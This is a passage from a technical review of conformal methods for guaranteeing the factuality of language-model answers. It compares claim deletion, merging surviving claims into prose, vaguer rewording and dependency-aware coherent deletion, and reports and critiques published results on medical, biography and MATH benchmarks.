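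The size of the improvement is less certain. On the same medical questions, Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of the claims with frequency scoring, compared with 2% in the table, so the baseline depends heavily on the set-up. The gain was also smaller on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists who checked the answers themselves. At the 90% target, MACI kept 15% of the claims according to the overall figure, or about 21% according to the breakdown by subject, while the single cutoff kept 13%. ExpertQA has the most carefully checked labels of the three datasets, so this result deserves the most weight.

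MACI also kept fewer claims under stricter targets. At a 95% target, it kept 30% of the claims in medical answers, 13% in biographies and 10% in ExpertQA.

### Whether the remaining text answers the question

Claim retention also counts claims that don't help the reader, so Chen and colleagues proposed further measures. The right-hand column gives their values for the pens example. In that example, a perfect scorer left the full solution in half the cases, only the remark about 60 pens in 20%, and nothing in 30%.

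| Measure | Definition | Pens |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | share of outputs with no false claims, counting empty ones as correct | 100% |
| Non-empty rate | share of outputs with at least one claim left | 70% |
| Non-vacuous factuality | share of non-empty outputs with no false claims | 100% |
| Power | average share of true claims that survive | 100% |
| Sufficient correctness | share of outputs with enough correct information to reach the answer | 50% |
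| Conditional sufficient correctness | the same share, among answers that had enough before deletion | 100% |

The last two rows separate the effect of deletion from the quality of the original answer. In the pens example, deletion did not harm any answer that was already good. Half the users still got no solution, because the model had not produced a correct one for them.

Chen and colleagues tested on biographies, Natural Questions and MATH, and made retrieval easy by always supplying a suitable reference text. For MATH, a language model wrote this text as background knowledge. Even so, at strict targets few true claims survived with any of the scorers, and many outputs were empty. At a 95% target, conditional sufficient correctness was at least as high as sufficient correctness throughout, with a wider gap on MATH and Natural Questions, so some of the answers that weren't useful after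 filtering had already lacked the needed information before it.

Deletion cannot fix that, but giving the model a good reference text can. On biographies of lesser-known people, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters produced sufficient answers about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the reference. Giving the scorer the reference also helped more true claims survive.

GPT-5-nano labeled the claims in this study as factual or not. On a sample of 200 claims, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a person by this measure. But because the students disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, a 95% guarantee should be read as 95% by GPT-5-nano's standard.

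### Cheap scorers that check the reference

Larger scorers did not reliably keep more true claims. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 32 billion. Asking the scorer for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging five replies helped. Asking it to reason step by step or point to supporting evidence did not consistently help.

DeBERTa, the small entailment model that did so well against much larger scorers on biographies, has 184 million parameters and checks each claim against the whole reference text. Chen and colleagues say it uses over a hundred times less computation, but their own estimates imply a reduction of about 29-fold against gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold against Qwen3-8B, the two models in their end-to-end test. The reduction exceeds a hundredfold only against DeepSeek-R1, which was not part of that test.

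The result was less clear for mathematics. Stated confidence kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty, but with some models the entailment scores did better on sufficient correctness. A biography mostly restates facts from the reference, and an entailment model can recognise these. A step in a calculation usually doesn't appear in the background text, so the scorer has to work it out. For systems that answer from documents, a small entailment model is a sensible first choice, at least when retrieval finds the right document.

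### When new answers differ from the checked ones

Chen and colleagues tested the guarantee on mismatched data by reusing the hand-checked GPT-4 answers from 2024 to set cutoffs for newer open models answering questions from the same datasets. The share of error-free outputs often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and most of all on mathematics. Some entailment scorers still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models. Anyone who replaces the model behind a system should therefore recalibrate.

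Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. With an 80% target, answers in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups were error-free only 68%, 65% and 77% of the time. They resampled the calibration set to resemble the harder questions, using features such as length that require no fact-checking. This raised the first two rates to 76% and 84% but lowered the third to 75%. With a 90% target, resampling brought all three rates to at least 89%, but the share of claims kept in the medium-risk group fell from 55% to 27%.

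Chen and colleagues also ran a harsher test with distractors, which are plausible false claims. They had GPT-5-nano rewrite some true claims as errors, and kept only those the model rated as errors it might have made itself. When they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with these distractors, the share of error-free outputs dropped sharply. On mathematics, it fell rapidly even at 10%. This test is more severe than most ordinary changes in the data, since replacing a quarter of the true claims puts a hard-to-detect error in nearly every answer. It is closer to what might happen if a generator became much less reliable after its calibration.

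Adding distractors to the calibration set brought the error rate back to its guaranteed target, but only if the set had at least as many distractors as the test answers. The scorers could not distinguish distractors from true claims, so the cutoff rose until it removed both. Many more outputs were left empty, with the largest increase on mathematics.

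## Turning the surviving claims back into readable text

Deletion leaves a list of claims with gaps in it. A system can print the surviving sentences as they are, or have a language model merge them into new prose. It can also avoid the gaps by replacing each doubtful claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true.

### Printing the sentences as they stand

The simplest method, used by Emmenegger and colleagues, is to delete the sentences that fail and show the reader the rest. No model edits the text after scoring, so no new sentences can be added. The guarantee for the claims then also covers the text, as long as each sentence still means what it meant when it was checked.

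Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the one after it. Suppose an invented biography reads "Anna Holm was a composer. Her sister Clara was a painter. She died in Vienna in 1931." The checker approves the last sentence as a fact about Clara. If deletion removes only the middle sentence, the reader will think Anna died in Vienna.

The result can also be choppy, though this may matter less than expected. When language-model judges preferred reweighted biographies to these filtered ones, the difference came mainly from completeness and helpfulness, and less from fluency.

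### Merging the claims into new prose

Mohri and Hashimoto had only GPT-4's paraphrased claims to work with, so they used another GPT-4 call to turn the surviving ones into prose. The prompt contains the user's request, the claims, and an instruction to add nothing. If no claims survive, the reader gets a sentence saying that the model is unsure and recommending a search engine.

One of the biography prompts asked about John Estes. GPT-4 originally listed four people of that name (a blues musician, a Texas politician, an American football player and a screenwriter) and explained that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. After deletion and merging, the text began "Sleepy John Estes was an American blues guitarist, songwriter and vocalist" and gave his years of birth and death. This reads better than the original list and omits the false claims about the other men, but the reader no longer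 learns that the name is ambiguous.

The guarantee extends to the merged text only under an assumption, which Mohri and Hashimoto state formally. If M is the merging step, c₁ to c_n are the surviving claims and y* is the reference used for checking, then

y* supports M(c₁, …, c_n) if and only if y* supports every one of c₁, …, c_n

The merged text should assert exactly the surviving claims. If merging drops a claim, the reader loses information, but the text is still true if all the surviving claims were. Adding a claim is worse, because the text can then be false even if every surviving claim was true.

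When a model merges the surviving claims into readable text, a single connecting word can add a new claim. Suppose two claims survive, "The mill lost its largest customer in 1931" and "The mill closed in 1932", and the model writes "The mill lost its largest customer in 1931 and therefore closed in 1932." The word "therefore" adds the claim that losing the customer caused the closure, but the mill may have closed because it burned down. No scorer rated the causal claim and nobody checked it, so the calibration doesn't cover it.

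The published examples contain several additions of this sort, despite the instructions in the prompts. One mathematics problem asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly gave i⁻²⁵ as i (it is −i) and so got a total of 3i. Deletion removed both errors, but the merged text then included the equation i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ = i + i⁻²⁵ + i. This equation is true, but it adds a reasoning step that was not in the original answer and leaves the user with only one power to work out.

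Another addition was wrong. In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects called treeks, squigs and goolees, the surviving steps ended with 10T = 3(2T + G) + G. The merged text adds that this equation relates the weights of all three objects, but it contains only treeks (T) and goolees (G), because the substitution has just eliminated the squigs. The mistake is minor and was not in the original answer, though GPT-4 might have introduced it when splitting the answer rather than when merging the steps.

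Other traces are harmless but odd. A biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar says he took up sport "despite his condition", although the filtered text no longer mentions his polio. An answer about a basketball player describes him as someone "who is a person". A list of actors becomes a "star-studded cast". Mohri and Hashimoto would not label this an error, because they accept subjective statements.

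A merged text can also mislead without adding anything. In one problem, GPT-4 had to sum all the integers that satisfy two inequalities, and it wrongly identified them as −7 and 7. The filtered text leaves out that statement but ends with the claim that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader will naturally take 0 as the answer to the problem, when the correct answer is −15.

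One can get a guarantee for merged text without the assumption, because Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers any procedure that turns an answer and a cutoff into a text, provided that a high enough cutoff produces an abstention. This would mean merging each calibration answer at every possible cutoff, checking the merged texts, and choosing the cutoff from the results. But an answer with ten claims can produce ten different non-empty texts, and somebody would have to check them all. With the assumption, the checker judges each claim only once. Mohri and Hashimoto also suggest showing the list of claims beside the merged text, which takes much less work but relies on the reader to compare the two.

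### How often rewriting introduces errors

No one seems to have published a count of how often merging claims into prose adds or drops a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto finished their fact-checking before they ran their experiments, so their success rates of 80% to 95% must apply to the lists of claims, not the merged prose. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that repairing filtered text with a language model brings back the risk of made-up claims, but they did not test this.

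The closest evidence comes from automatic correction, where a verifier flags claims and a rewriter tries to replace them with correct ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 160 cases in which such a system had corrected an answer about heart disease. In 59 of them, the flagged claim was a hallucination. The system fixed 38 cleanly, narrowed 8 to safer claims, introduced a new error in 4, and left 6 unresolved. The other 3 were mixed or resisted correction.

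Rewriting also made some correct claims worse. In 15 cases, the verifier wrongly rejected a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error. In 11 more, the claim was medically defensible but the supplied guidelines did not support it, and the rewriter typically weakened it until the verifier accepted it, which is safe but loses content for the reader.

The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors. Of these, 26 were original hallucinations that the system had failed to fix, and 17 (35%) were new errors that the corrections had introduced. The first drafts had contained 284 hallucinations, and the paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold. That fits if one counts only the 26 unfixed hallucinations, but the reduction is closer to sixfold if one counts all 49 errors.

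Merging should go wrong less often than correction, because a merger is told to preserve the text's claims while a corrector has to change them, so the 35% is not an estimate for merging. It does show why the rewriting step should be checked separately. Once filtering has removed most of the original errors, even a few new ones can make up a large part of the errors that remain.

### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

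Deletion works poorly for an answer that consists of a single fact, because it removes the whole answer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make the answer less specific instead. If a model is inclined to say that the largest city in the United States by population is Los Angeles, their method might have it say that the largest city is on the coast, which is true of the correct answer, New York.

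The idea comes from a branch of philosophy that treats a claim as the set of possible situations in which it would be true. A vaguer claim is true in more situations, so it is less likely to be wrong. "I don't know" is the vaguest answer because it rules out none of them.

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and the system counts the answers in each group.
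3. Starting from the largest group, the system adds other groups one or more at a time, which produces a series of larger and larger sets.
4. For each set, the second model writes a statement that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.

The system adds groups in order of similarity to those already in the set. If most answers to "When did Brexit happen?" are 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is the more common answer. Otherwise the answers in the set might have nothing in common that a short statement could describe.

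In the fourth step, the prompt presents the set as the beliefs of a person who is unsure of the answer. Without this framing, the second model tended to leave the wrong answers in the set out of the statement.

The table applies this to the city question, with invented counts of 45 answers for Los Angeles, 30 for New York and 25 for Chicago. The threshold is how many of the 100 answers the set must cover.

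| Threshold | Answers in the set | Statement about the largest US city |
|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | Los Angeles | It is Los Angeles |
| 46–75 | Los Angeles, New York | It is a coastal city |
| 76–100 | Los Angeles, New York, Chicago | It is a major American city |

Jiang and colleagues use calibration questions to choose the threshold. The second model writes each statement separately, so a larger set does not always produce a safer statement than the one before, and the error rate can increase as the threshold rises. They therefore use a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which allows for such increases. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the tolerated level. It accepts the threshold only if the calibration questions produced so few errors that this hypothesis is implausible.

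The guarantee for deletion is an average over calibration sets. Learn-Then-Test instead guarantees that the calibration set will yield a threshold whose true error rate is within the limit, with a high probability that the user chooses. This suits someone who calibrates only once.

### Accuracy against specificity

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the answers and GPT-4o made them vaguer. On both sets, the share of correct statements rose with the threshold and stayed close to the guaranteed level. For a SimpleQA question about where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model usually answered Kyiv, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but the same phrase without "central or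 eastern" was right.

On SimpleQA, the vaguer statements were correct much more often than the answers of a system that refused the questions it was least sure about. With enough vagueness, the small Llama model was also right more often than GPT-4o, which gets about 38% of these questions right. The two results aren't really comparable, because GPT-4o has to give the specific answer.

The grading was also very lenient. The grader's instructions allow it to accept "something" when the right answer is "lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Such statements meet the error target for the same reason that a blank answer does under deletion, so the accuracy figures mean little without a measure of how informative the statements are.

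Jiang and colleagues measured detail by how unexpected a statement is, given the question. The score fell steadily as the threshold rose, so the user can choose how much detail to give up for more accuracy. Asking a model to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough worked less well and soon produced statements with little content.

One of the researchers also checked 53 of the statements by hand, picking out the answers that fitted each one. About 81% of the answers picked belonged to the statement's set, and the picks included 91% of the answers in the set. So the statements usually described their sets well, though many were slightly too broad or too narrow. These mismatches reduce accuracy or detail but do not break the guarantee, because calibration is done on the finished statements.

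Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small Llama model to make a claim vaguer in a single step. They trained it on 3,770 examples from the two question sets and tested it on claims from biographies. The share of supported claims increased as they required more confidence. But they had set the confidence levels using short questions, so the guarantee does not apply to biographies without new calibration.

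Some of the trained model's rewrites work well. For example, it changed the claim that the village of Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district to a claim that it is in a district of the Indian state of Maharashtra. Other rewrites are nearly empty, such as the statement that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played a positive number of one-day internationals. The model also turned a claim about one poet's use of a rhyming device into a general remark about classical Urdu poetry that no longer mentions the poet.

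In the worst cases, the model replaces a doubtful claim with a different one. When asked for high confidence about Tim Whitnall's date of birth, it wrote that no information about it is available. The model expressed its own uncertainty as a claim about what anyone can find out, and that claim may well be false.

### Choosing between the three

| | Fluency | Information kept | When the guarantee holds |
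|---|---|---|---|
| Print the sentences | Choppy, sometimes with unclear pronouns | The surviving claims, in their original words | If each sentence keeps the meaning it had when checked |
| Merge into prose | Smooth, with occasional odd phrases | The surviving claims, unless merging drops some | If merging adds no claims, or if somebody calibrates on the merged texts |
| Make claims vaguer | Natural for single statements | Something on every question, sometimes very little | For short answers, by a lenient standard of correctness |

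For biographies and other texts whose facts mostly stand alone, printing the sentences is the safest default. Its main failure is a misplaced pronoun or connecting word, and a program could flag many of these. Merging makes more sense when the reader needs polished prose and can see the checked claims beside it. Vaguer wording works best for places, dates and quantities, which have natural broader categories.

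None of the three corrects a faulty calculation. In the pens example, answer B starts with a wrong total of 56. Changing this to "between 50 and 70 pens" makes the first line true, but the next step needs an exact number to subtract from, and the later count of 48 unbroken pens is still wrong.

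## Deletion when one claim rests on another

Deletion with a single cutoff treats each claim separately, according to its own score. This works for the separate facts in a biography, but it can break a calculation, where each step uses the results of earlier ones.

### A missing step in a straight-line problem

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) show this with a competition problem in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. The task is to find p + q, given that the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p+2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line. GPT-4 solved it in eight steps, and the researchers filtered its solution with Mohri and Hashimoto's method (ordinary deletion) and with their own (coherent deletion), both at α = 0.1.

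| Step | Claim | Ordinary deletion | Coherent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is −3/2 | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | The slope is also −9/(p−2) | deletes | keeps |
| 3 | Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p−2) | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | So p = 8 | deletes | deletes |
| 5 | The slope is also (q+5)/11 | keeps | keeps |
| 6 | Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q+5)/11 | keeps | keeps |
| 7 | So q = −16.5 (false) | deletes | deletes |
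| 8 | So p + q = −8.5 (false) | deletes | deletes |

GPT-4 forgot to subtract 5 in step 7. The correct value of q is −21.5, which makes the sum −13.5. Both methods remove the two errors, along with the correct step 4. They differ only on step 2. Without it, step 3 sets "these" equal when only one slope has appeared, and the reader has to work out where −9/(p−2) came from. Ordinary deletion still counts this output as a success, because it contains no false claim. (The paper's appendix appears to print the two outputs under each other's headings. The table follows the main figure.)

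### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. A list of claims y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if, for every i,

yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the prompt and accepted knowledge

Accepted knowledge is what a reference such as a mathematics textbook contains, but it also depends on the question. A solution may normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the task is to prove it. The researchers leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild, and in practice the annotator decides what counts as deducible.

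Each claim in a coherently factual list must follow from accepted knowledge and from claims that have already passed, so the list contains no false claims. Even a true claim fails if the claims it rests on are missing. In the pens example, "48 unbroken pens, 12 each" fails because 48 can't be derived from the remaining text.

The order of the claims matters too, because a solution has to define a variable before using it. The claims don't have to be relevant, so a series of correct but pointless deductions would pass. The researchers saw no need to require relevance, because the models they studied consistently tried to answer the question.

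### Building the graph and filtering with it

Deleting claims coherently requires knowing which claims rely on others, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to draw a dependency graph for each solution. For each claim, GPT-4o returns a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every other claim that the claim relies on. The prompt includes a four-claim example about whether the curve y = x/(x²+1) has vertical asymptotes. The last claim, that it has none, relies on the second and third, so its row is 0, 1, 1, 0. The researchers also told GPT-4o to record reliance even where a step is wrong, so the graph does not show whether a step is right.

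The researchers scored claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency method. They also tried averaging each claim's score with the median score of the claims that rest on it. This can keep a step from being deleted when other answers skip it but repeat the results that follow from it.

The method then tries every possible cutoff. At each one, it keeps the claims that score high enough, then goes through them in order and removes any whose supports are missing. An answer with K claims produces at most K+1 candidate texts, including the empty one.

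Take answer C from the pens example, with invented scores:

| Claim | Rests on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pens in all | the prompt | 0.90 |
| 56 unbroken pens (false) | 60 pens in all | 0.50 |
| 14 pens per person (false) | 56 unbroken pens | 0.80 |

At a cutoff of 0.6, ordinary deletion keeps the first and last claims. Coherent deletion also removes the last one, because it rests on a deleted claim.

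Calibration works as before, except that r is now the lowest cutoff for which the candidate text is coherently factual at that cutoff and every higher one. For answer C, ordinary deletion needs a cutoff of 0.81 to remove "14 pens per person". Coherent deletion needs only 0.51, because removing "56 unbroken pens" also removes the other error.

On average, at least 1−α of the outputs are then coherently factual. This lower bound holds even if the graphs are bad, because incoherent candidates in the calibration set raise the cutoff. However, it requires annotators to judge the candidate texts, and the number of possible texts can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Annotators can do less work by judging each claim once, assuming its supports are true, and relying on the graph for the rest. On MATH, the researchers calibrated with these claim-level labels and tested with judgments of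 the candidate texts, and the results stayed within the predicted range.

### Why pruning afterwards misses the target

A simpler method would be to run ordinary deletion with the usual cutoff and then remove any claim that has lost its supports. With a good graph, the remaining text is coherent, but the extra deletions push errors below the level the user allowed and remove true claims in the process.

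This is because ordinary calibration sets the cutoff as if scores alone had to remove every false claim. Answer C adds 0.81 to the sorted list only because of "14 pens per person", which pruning would remove at any cutoff above 0.50. With good graphs, calibrating on the pruned texts never gives an answer a higher value than ordinary calibration does, and often gives a lower one. The final cutoff is therefore the same or lower, and more claims survive.

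In tests by Rubin-Toles and colleagues, pruning afterwards often overshot the requested share of coherently factual outputs and kept fewer claims than coherent deletion at the same requested target. At the same achieved error rate, the two methods kept a similar number of claims. A user willing to find the right setting by trial and error could therefore prune afterwards and keep about as many claims, but the stated α would no longer describe the output.

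### Results on mathematics problems

The researchers reused GPT-4's solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's MATH experiment. Coherent deletion made 90% of the outputs coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims, or 85% of the outputs while keeping nearly 90% of the claims. With the averaged scores, it kept at least 40% of the claims even at the strictest targets. Ordinary deletion fell short of its targets when judged by coherent factuality.

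A plain chain, in which each step rests on the one before, kept fewer claims than GPT-4o's graphs at most targets, because deleting one doubtful step also deletes every step after it. The chain did better on FELM, a set that includes verbal reasoning problems, probably because those solutions are closer to linear.

At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer under both coherent and ordinary deletion. Either method can do better on an individual problem. In a compound-interest problem, ordinary deletion removed the formula but kept three sentences explaining its symbols, while coherent deletion kept the formula. In a problem about the smallest number for which a square root is defined, ordinary deletion left an incoherent text that included the correct answer, 11/2, while coherent deletion stopped one line earlier and omitted it.

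The coherent texts were easier to check. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each filtered solution contained an error, using only cases where the two methods gave different texts. When a solution had no false claims, GPT-4o wrongly reported an error in about 22% of the coherent texts and 41% of the ordinary ones. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the figures were about 20% and 31%. A gap in the reasoning can apparently make a correct text look wrong, at least to a language model. The researchers left tests with human readers for later work.

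### Filling the gaps back in

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the model the original question with the claims that survived filtering and asked it to complete the solution. They counted the result as correct only if every new claim and all the reasoning were right. When the model started without any of these claims, 28% of the solutions contained an error.

| α used for filtering | Error rate after coherent deletion and completion | Error rate after ordinary deletion and completion |
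|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

At α = 0.05, the ordinary output barely helped. The researchers suggest that coherent fragments are easier to build on. Ordinary deletion may also have left so little text at this strict target that the model was almost starting from scratch. The researchers did not have the model revise its own unfiltered solution for comparison, so some of the improvement may come simply from a second attempt.

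The guarantee also doesn't cover the completed solutions. A filter set to α = 0.05 allows errors in 5% of its outputs, but the completed solutions were wrong 10% of the time. The higher error rate could still be worth accepting for a student who needs a full solution.

### Where the graphs fail

This approach relies on a model that can tell which claims rest on which. The first ten graphs from GPT-4o all met the researchers' conditions and differed from hand-drawn ideal graphs by an average of 1.8 edits. Only four of the first ten graphs from Llama-3.1-70B met them, and the average difference was 10.7 edits. Llama sometimes drew loops, in which a claim ends up resting on itself, and the researchers replaced those graphs with a plain chain.

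GPT-4o struggled with long solutions that contained many claims. This is a serious limitation, because long solutions have the most dependencies to track. The check on ten graphs gives little evidence of how often GPT-4o makes mistakes on long solutions.

For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. A person's date of birth doesn't follow from their profession, or the other way round, so the arrows have little to represent. Biographies do contain some dependence, such as a pronoun that refers to an earlier name, but the graph prompt concerns only what a claim depends on to be true.

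### Training the scorer with the graph in place

In coherent deletion, a low score on an early step can remove a whole chain of correct steps, so bad scores do more damage than in ordinary deletion. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) trained a scorer to keep as many true claims as possible after the graph filter. Cherian and colleagues had done this for ordinary deletion, where the claims don't affect one another.

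Training adjusts the scorer's weights in small steps and needs to measure what each adjustment does. With a hard cutoff, a small change in a score usually does nothing and occasionally deletes half the solution. Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced the hard decision with a degree of survival between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s−t)/T))

Here s is the claim's score, t is the cutoff and T sets how gradual the change is. The researchers then took a weighted geometric mean of the p values for the claim and everything it rests on, which falls towards zero if any one of those values does. With t = 0.6 and equal weights, the result for "14 pens per person" in answer C is 0.61 when T = 0.1 and 0.04 when T = 0.01, the latter being close to the hard decision to delete. They smoothed the calibration step in a similar way. After training, they put the scorer back into the original algorithm with its hard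 cutoffs, so the usual guarantee applies.

The test used 202 MATH problems that GPT-5-mini had solved, with about 7.3 claims per solution. The scorer combined 30 features of each claim, including its frequency score, its position and its connections in the graph.

| Target | Claims kept with frequency scores | Claims kept with the trained scorer | Coherently factual outputs with the trained scorer |
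|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 96.6% |
| 95% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 95.6% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 141% is at the 97% target, but it still leaves fewer than two claims per solution. The gain at 90% is more useful, raising the share of claims kept from a little under half to about four fifths. The trained scorer met four of the eight targets from 90% to 97% and missed the others by less than half a percentage point.

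The frequency-score column also gives reason for caution about the earlier results. The same method kept close to 80% of the claims at a 90% target in 2025, but only about 46% here. Because 81% of these solutions were entirely correct before any filtering, most of the claims it deleted must have been true.

For example, all 12 claims in one solution were correct, but it used Vieta's formulas, a valid shortcut that rarely appeared in the model's alternative answers. Key steps therefore had a frequency score of zero, and coherent deletion with frequency scores removed all 12 claims. The trained scorer kept nine. It rated one zero-frequency step highly, mainly because the step came late in the solution and was well connected in the graph.

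Those features give little indication of whether a step is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may do worse on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. The best single graph feature, used alone as the score, came fairly close to the trained scorer at some targets.

On FELM, the trained scorer gained less, and plain frequency scores kept more claims than it did at targets from 92% to 94%. The largest reported gain on FELM, 61%, is doubtful because it is at a 99% target, where the method rejects every claim, according to the paper's limitations section.

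An off-the-shelf classifier trained to predict correct claims kept almost no claims at strict targets, even with the same features and graphs. Good average accuracy is evidently not enough, probably because the cutoff depends on the worst-scored errors, and training on all claims equally does not specifically reduce those errors.

### Regenerating from the last accepted step

Another option is to check the steps while the model is still writing. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that generates a solution and checks its sentences in order. It stops at the first one that looks wrong, keeps the accepted sentences and asks the model to continue from there. The checks combine fixed rules for obvious violations of physical laws with a language model's judgement. The model therefore replaces a wrong step before building on it.

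On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Its output was scientifically valid 91.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4. At a 90% target, it kept 80% of the claims, while filtering each claim separately kept 65%. It averaged about two generation attempts and 16 checks per problem, at a reported 2.3 times the cost of plain generation.

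These numbers may be unreliable. The paper claims that its system beats recent reasoning models on every benchmark, but it reports 48.9% accuracy on MATH for the system and 71.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Elsewhere it gives the system's MATH accuracy as 47.9%, and it reports two different scores for GPT-4 on PhyX. Some versions with a component removed got more PhyX answers right than the full system, and some apparently cost more to run. The proof that every accepted sentence is correct assumes that any sentence that passes the check is true. The paper says that biography graphs also contained loops, but that passage repeats Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation.

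### True claims that mislead together

A dependency graph shows only which claims need others to justify them. True claims that have all their support can still mislead in combination.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies biographies of people who share a name. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a namesake from American football. Each claim has support in Wikipedia, so a perfect claim-by-claim scorer would keep them all, leaving a biography that matches no real person.

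To measure the problem, the researchers collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave five models passages about each name and asked for a biography. FActScore, the usual measure, is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The researchers' stricter version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best fits the group, and checks the group against that person's page alone. A biography of John Hemming that combined three men scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

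When human annotators applied both measures, the stricter one gave scores 8% to 16% lower for Llama and Tulu, two open models. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. These models date from 2023 and the names were ambiguous on purpose, so current systems probably mix people up less often. But deletion can introduce this mistake into an answer that had kept the two people apart. If "Another Dick Hanley worked in American football" scores badly and is deleted, while the next sentence, "He died in 1970", scores well and is kept, the answer now gives the wrong date of death for the swimmer.

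The order of events can mislead in the same way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell them as if they had happened in the new order. In one original summary, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the altered version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. Human annotators checked 200 of the altered texts and found that almost all had changed the meaning while leaving the events intact.

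FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, did no better than chance at telling the true summaries from the altered ones (AUROC 0.50). GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text at once, reached 0.64, or 0.59 when few events were out of order. The researchers then built a scorer that checks the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it improved on existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. The altered texts were deliberately deceptive, so the study shows what the scorers miss but doesn't measure how often models make such errors unprompted. Printing the sentences that survive deletion in their original order avoids most of the risk of misordering events, which remains if they are merged into new prose.

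Deletion most closely resembles omission. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines how facts from news articles drop out when several language models discuss the articles, and asks a model whether the remaining facts would seriously mislead a reader. Losing a caveat, a condition or a piece of counterevidence can seriously mislead even when much of the content survives. Suppose an answer says that a drug halved the number of heart attacks in a trial, and then that the trial had only 40 patients. Both claims are true, and the first doesn't depend on the second, so a dependency graph allows deletion to remove the caveat and keep the result.

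Frequency scoring may make this more likely. The main result appears in all of the alternative answers, but a caveat that only some of them mention gets a low score, as the uncommon steps with Vieta's formulas did.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes between whether each fragment is true, what the fragments jointly support, and what the reader accepts. Ordinary deletion controls only whether each fragment is true. Coherent deletion also checks whether each fragment follows from the others, but neither method tests what a reader will conclude.

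In principle, conformal calibration could also cover misleading text, if annotators marked each candidate text as misleading or not. As with merged prose, they would have to read a version of every calibration answer for each possible cutoff. The cutoff could also be very high, because a text that is safe with its caveat may become misleading when the next deletion removes the caveat.

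## Reweighting whole answers by their scores

Deletion can mislead because the claims it keeps lose their context. Reweighted sampling never edits an answer. The method that Emmenegger and colleagues developed at MIT either keeps a whole answer in the model's distribution or removes all of it.

The weight depends on S(y|x), the product of the claim scores:

Φ(y|x) = 1 if S(y|x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

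Here τ (tau) is the cutoff. Dividing by the acceptance share Z then rescales the probabilities of the answers that reach it.

The earlier pens example assumed a perfect scorer. The table shows invented scores from an imperfect scorer for the same three answers. Each score assumes that the earlier steps are right.

| Answer | Base probability | Claim scores | Product | Probability at τ = 0.5 | Probability at τ = 0.7 |
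|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.625 | 1 |
| B (false) | 0.3 | 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C (false) | 0.2 | 0.97, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

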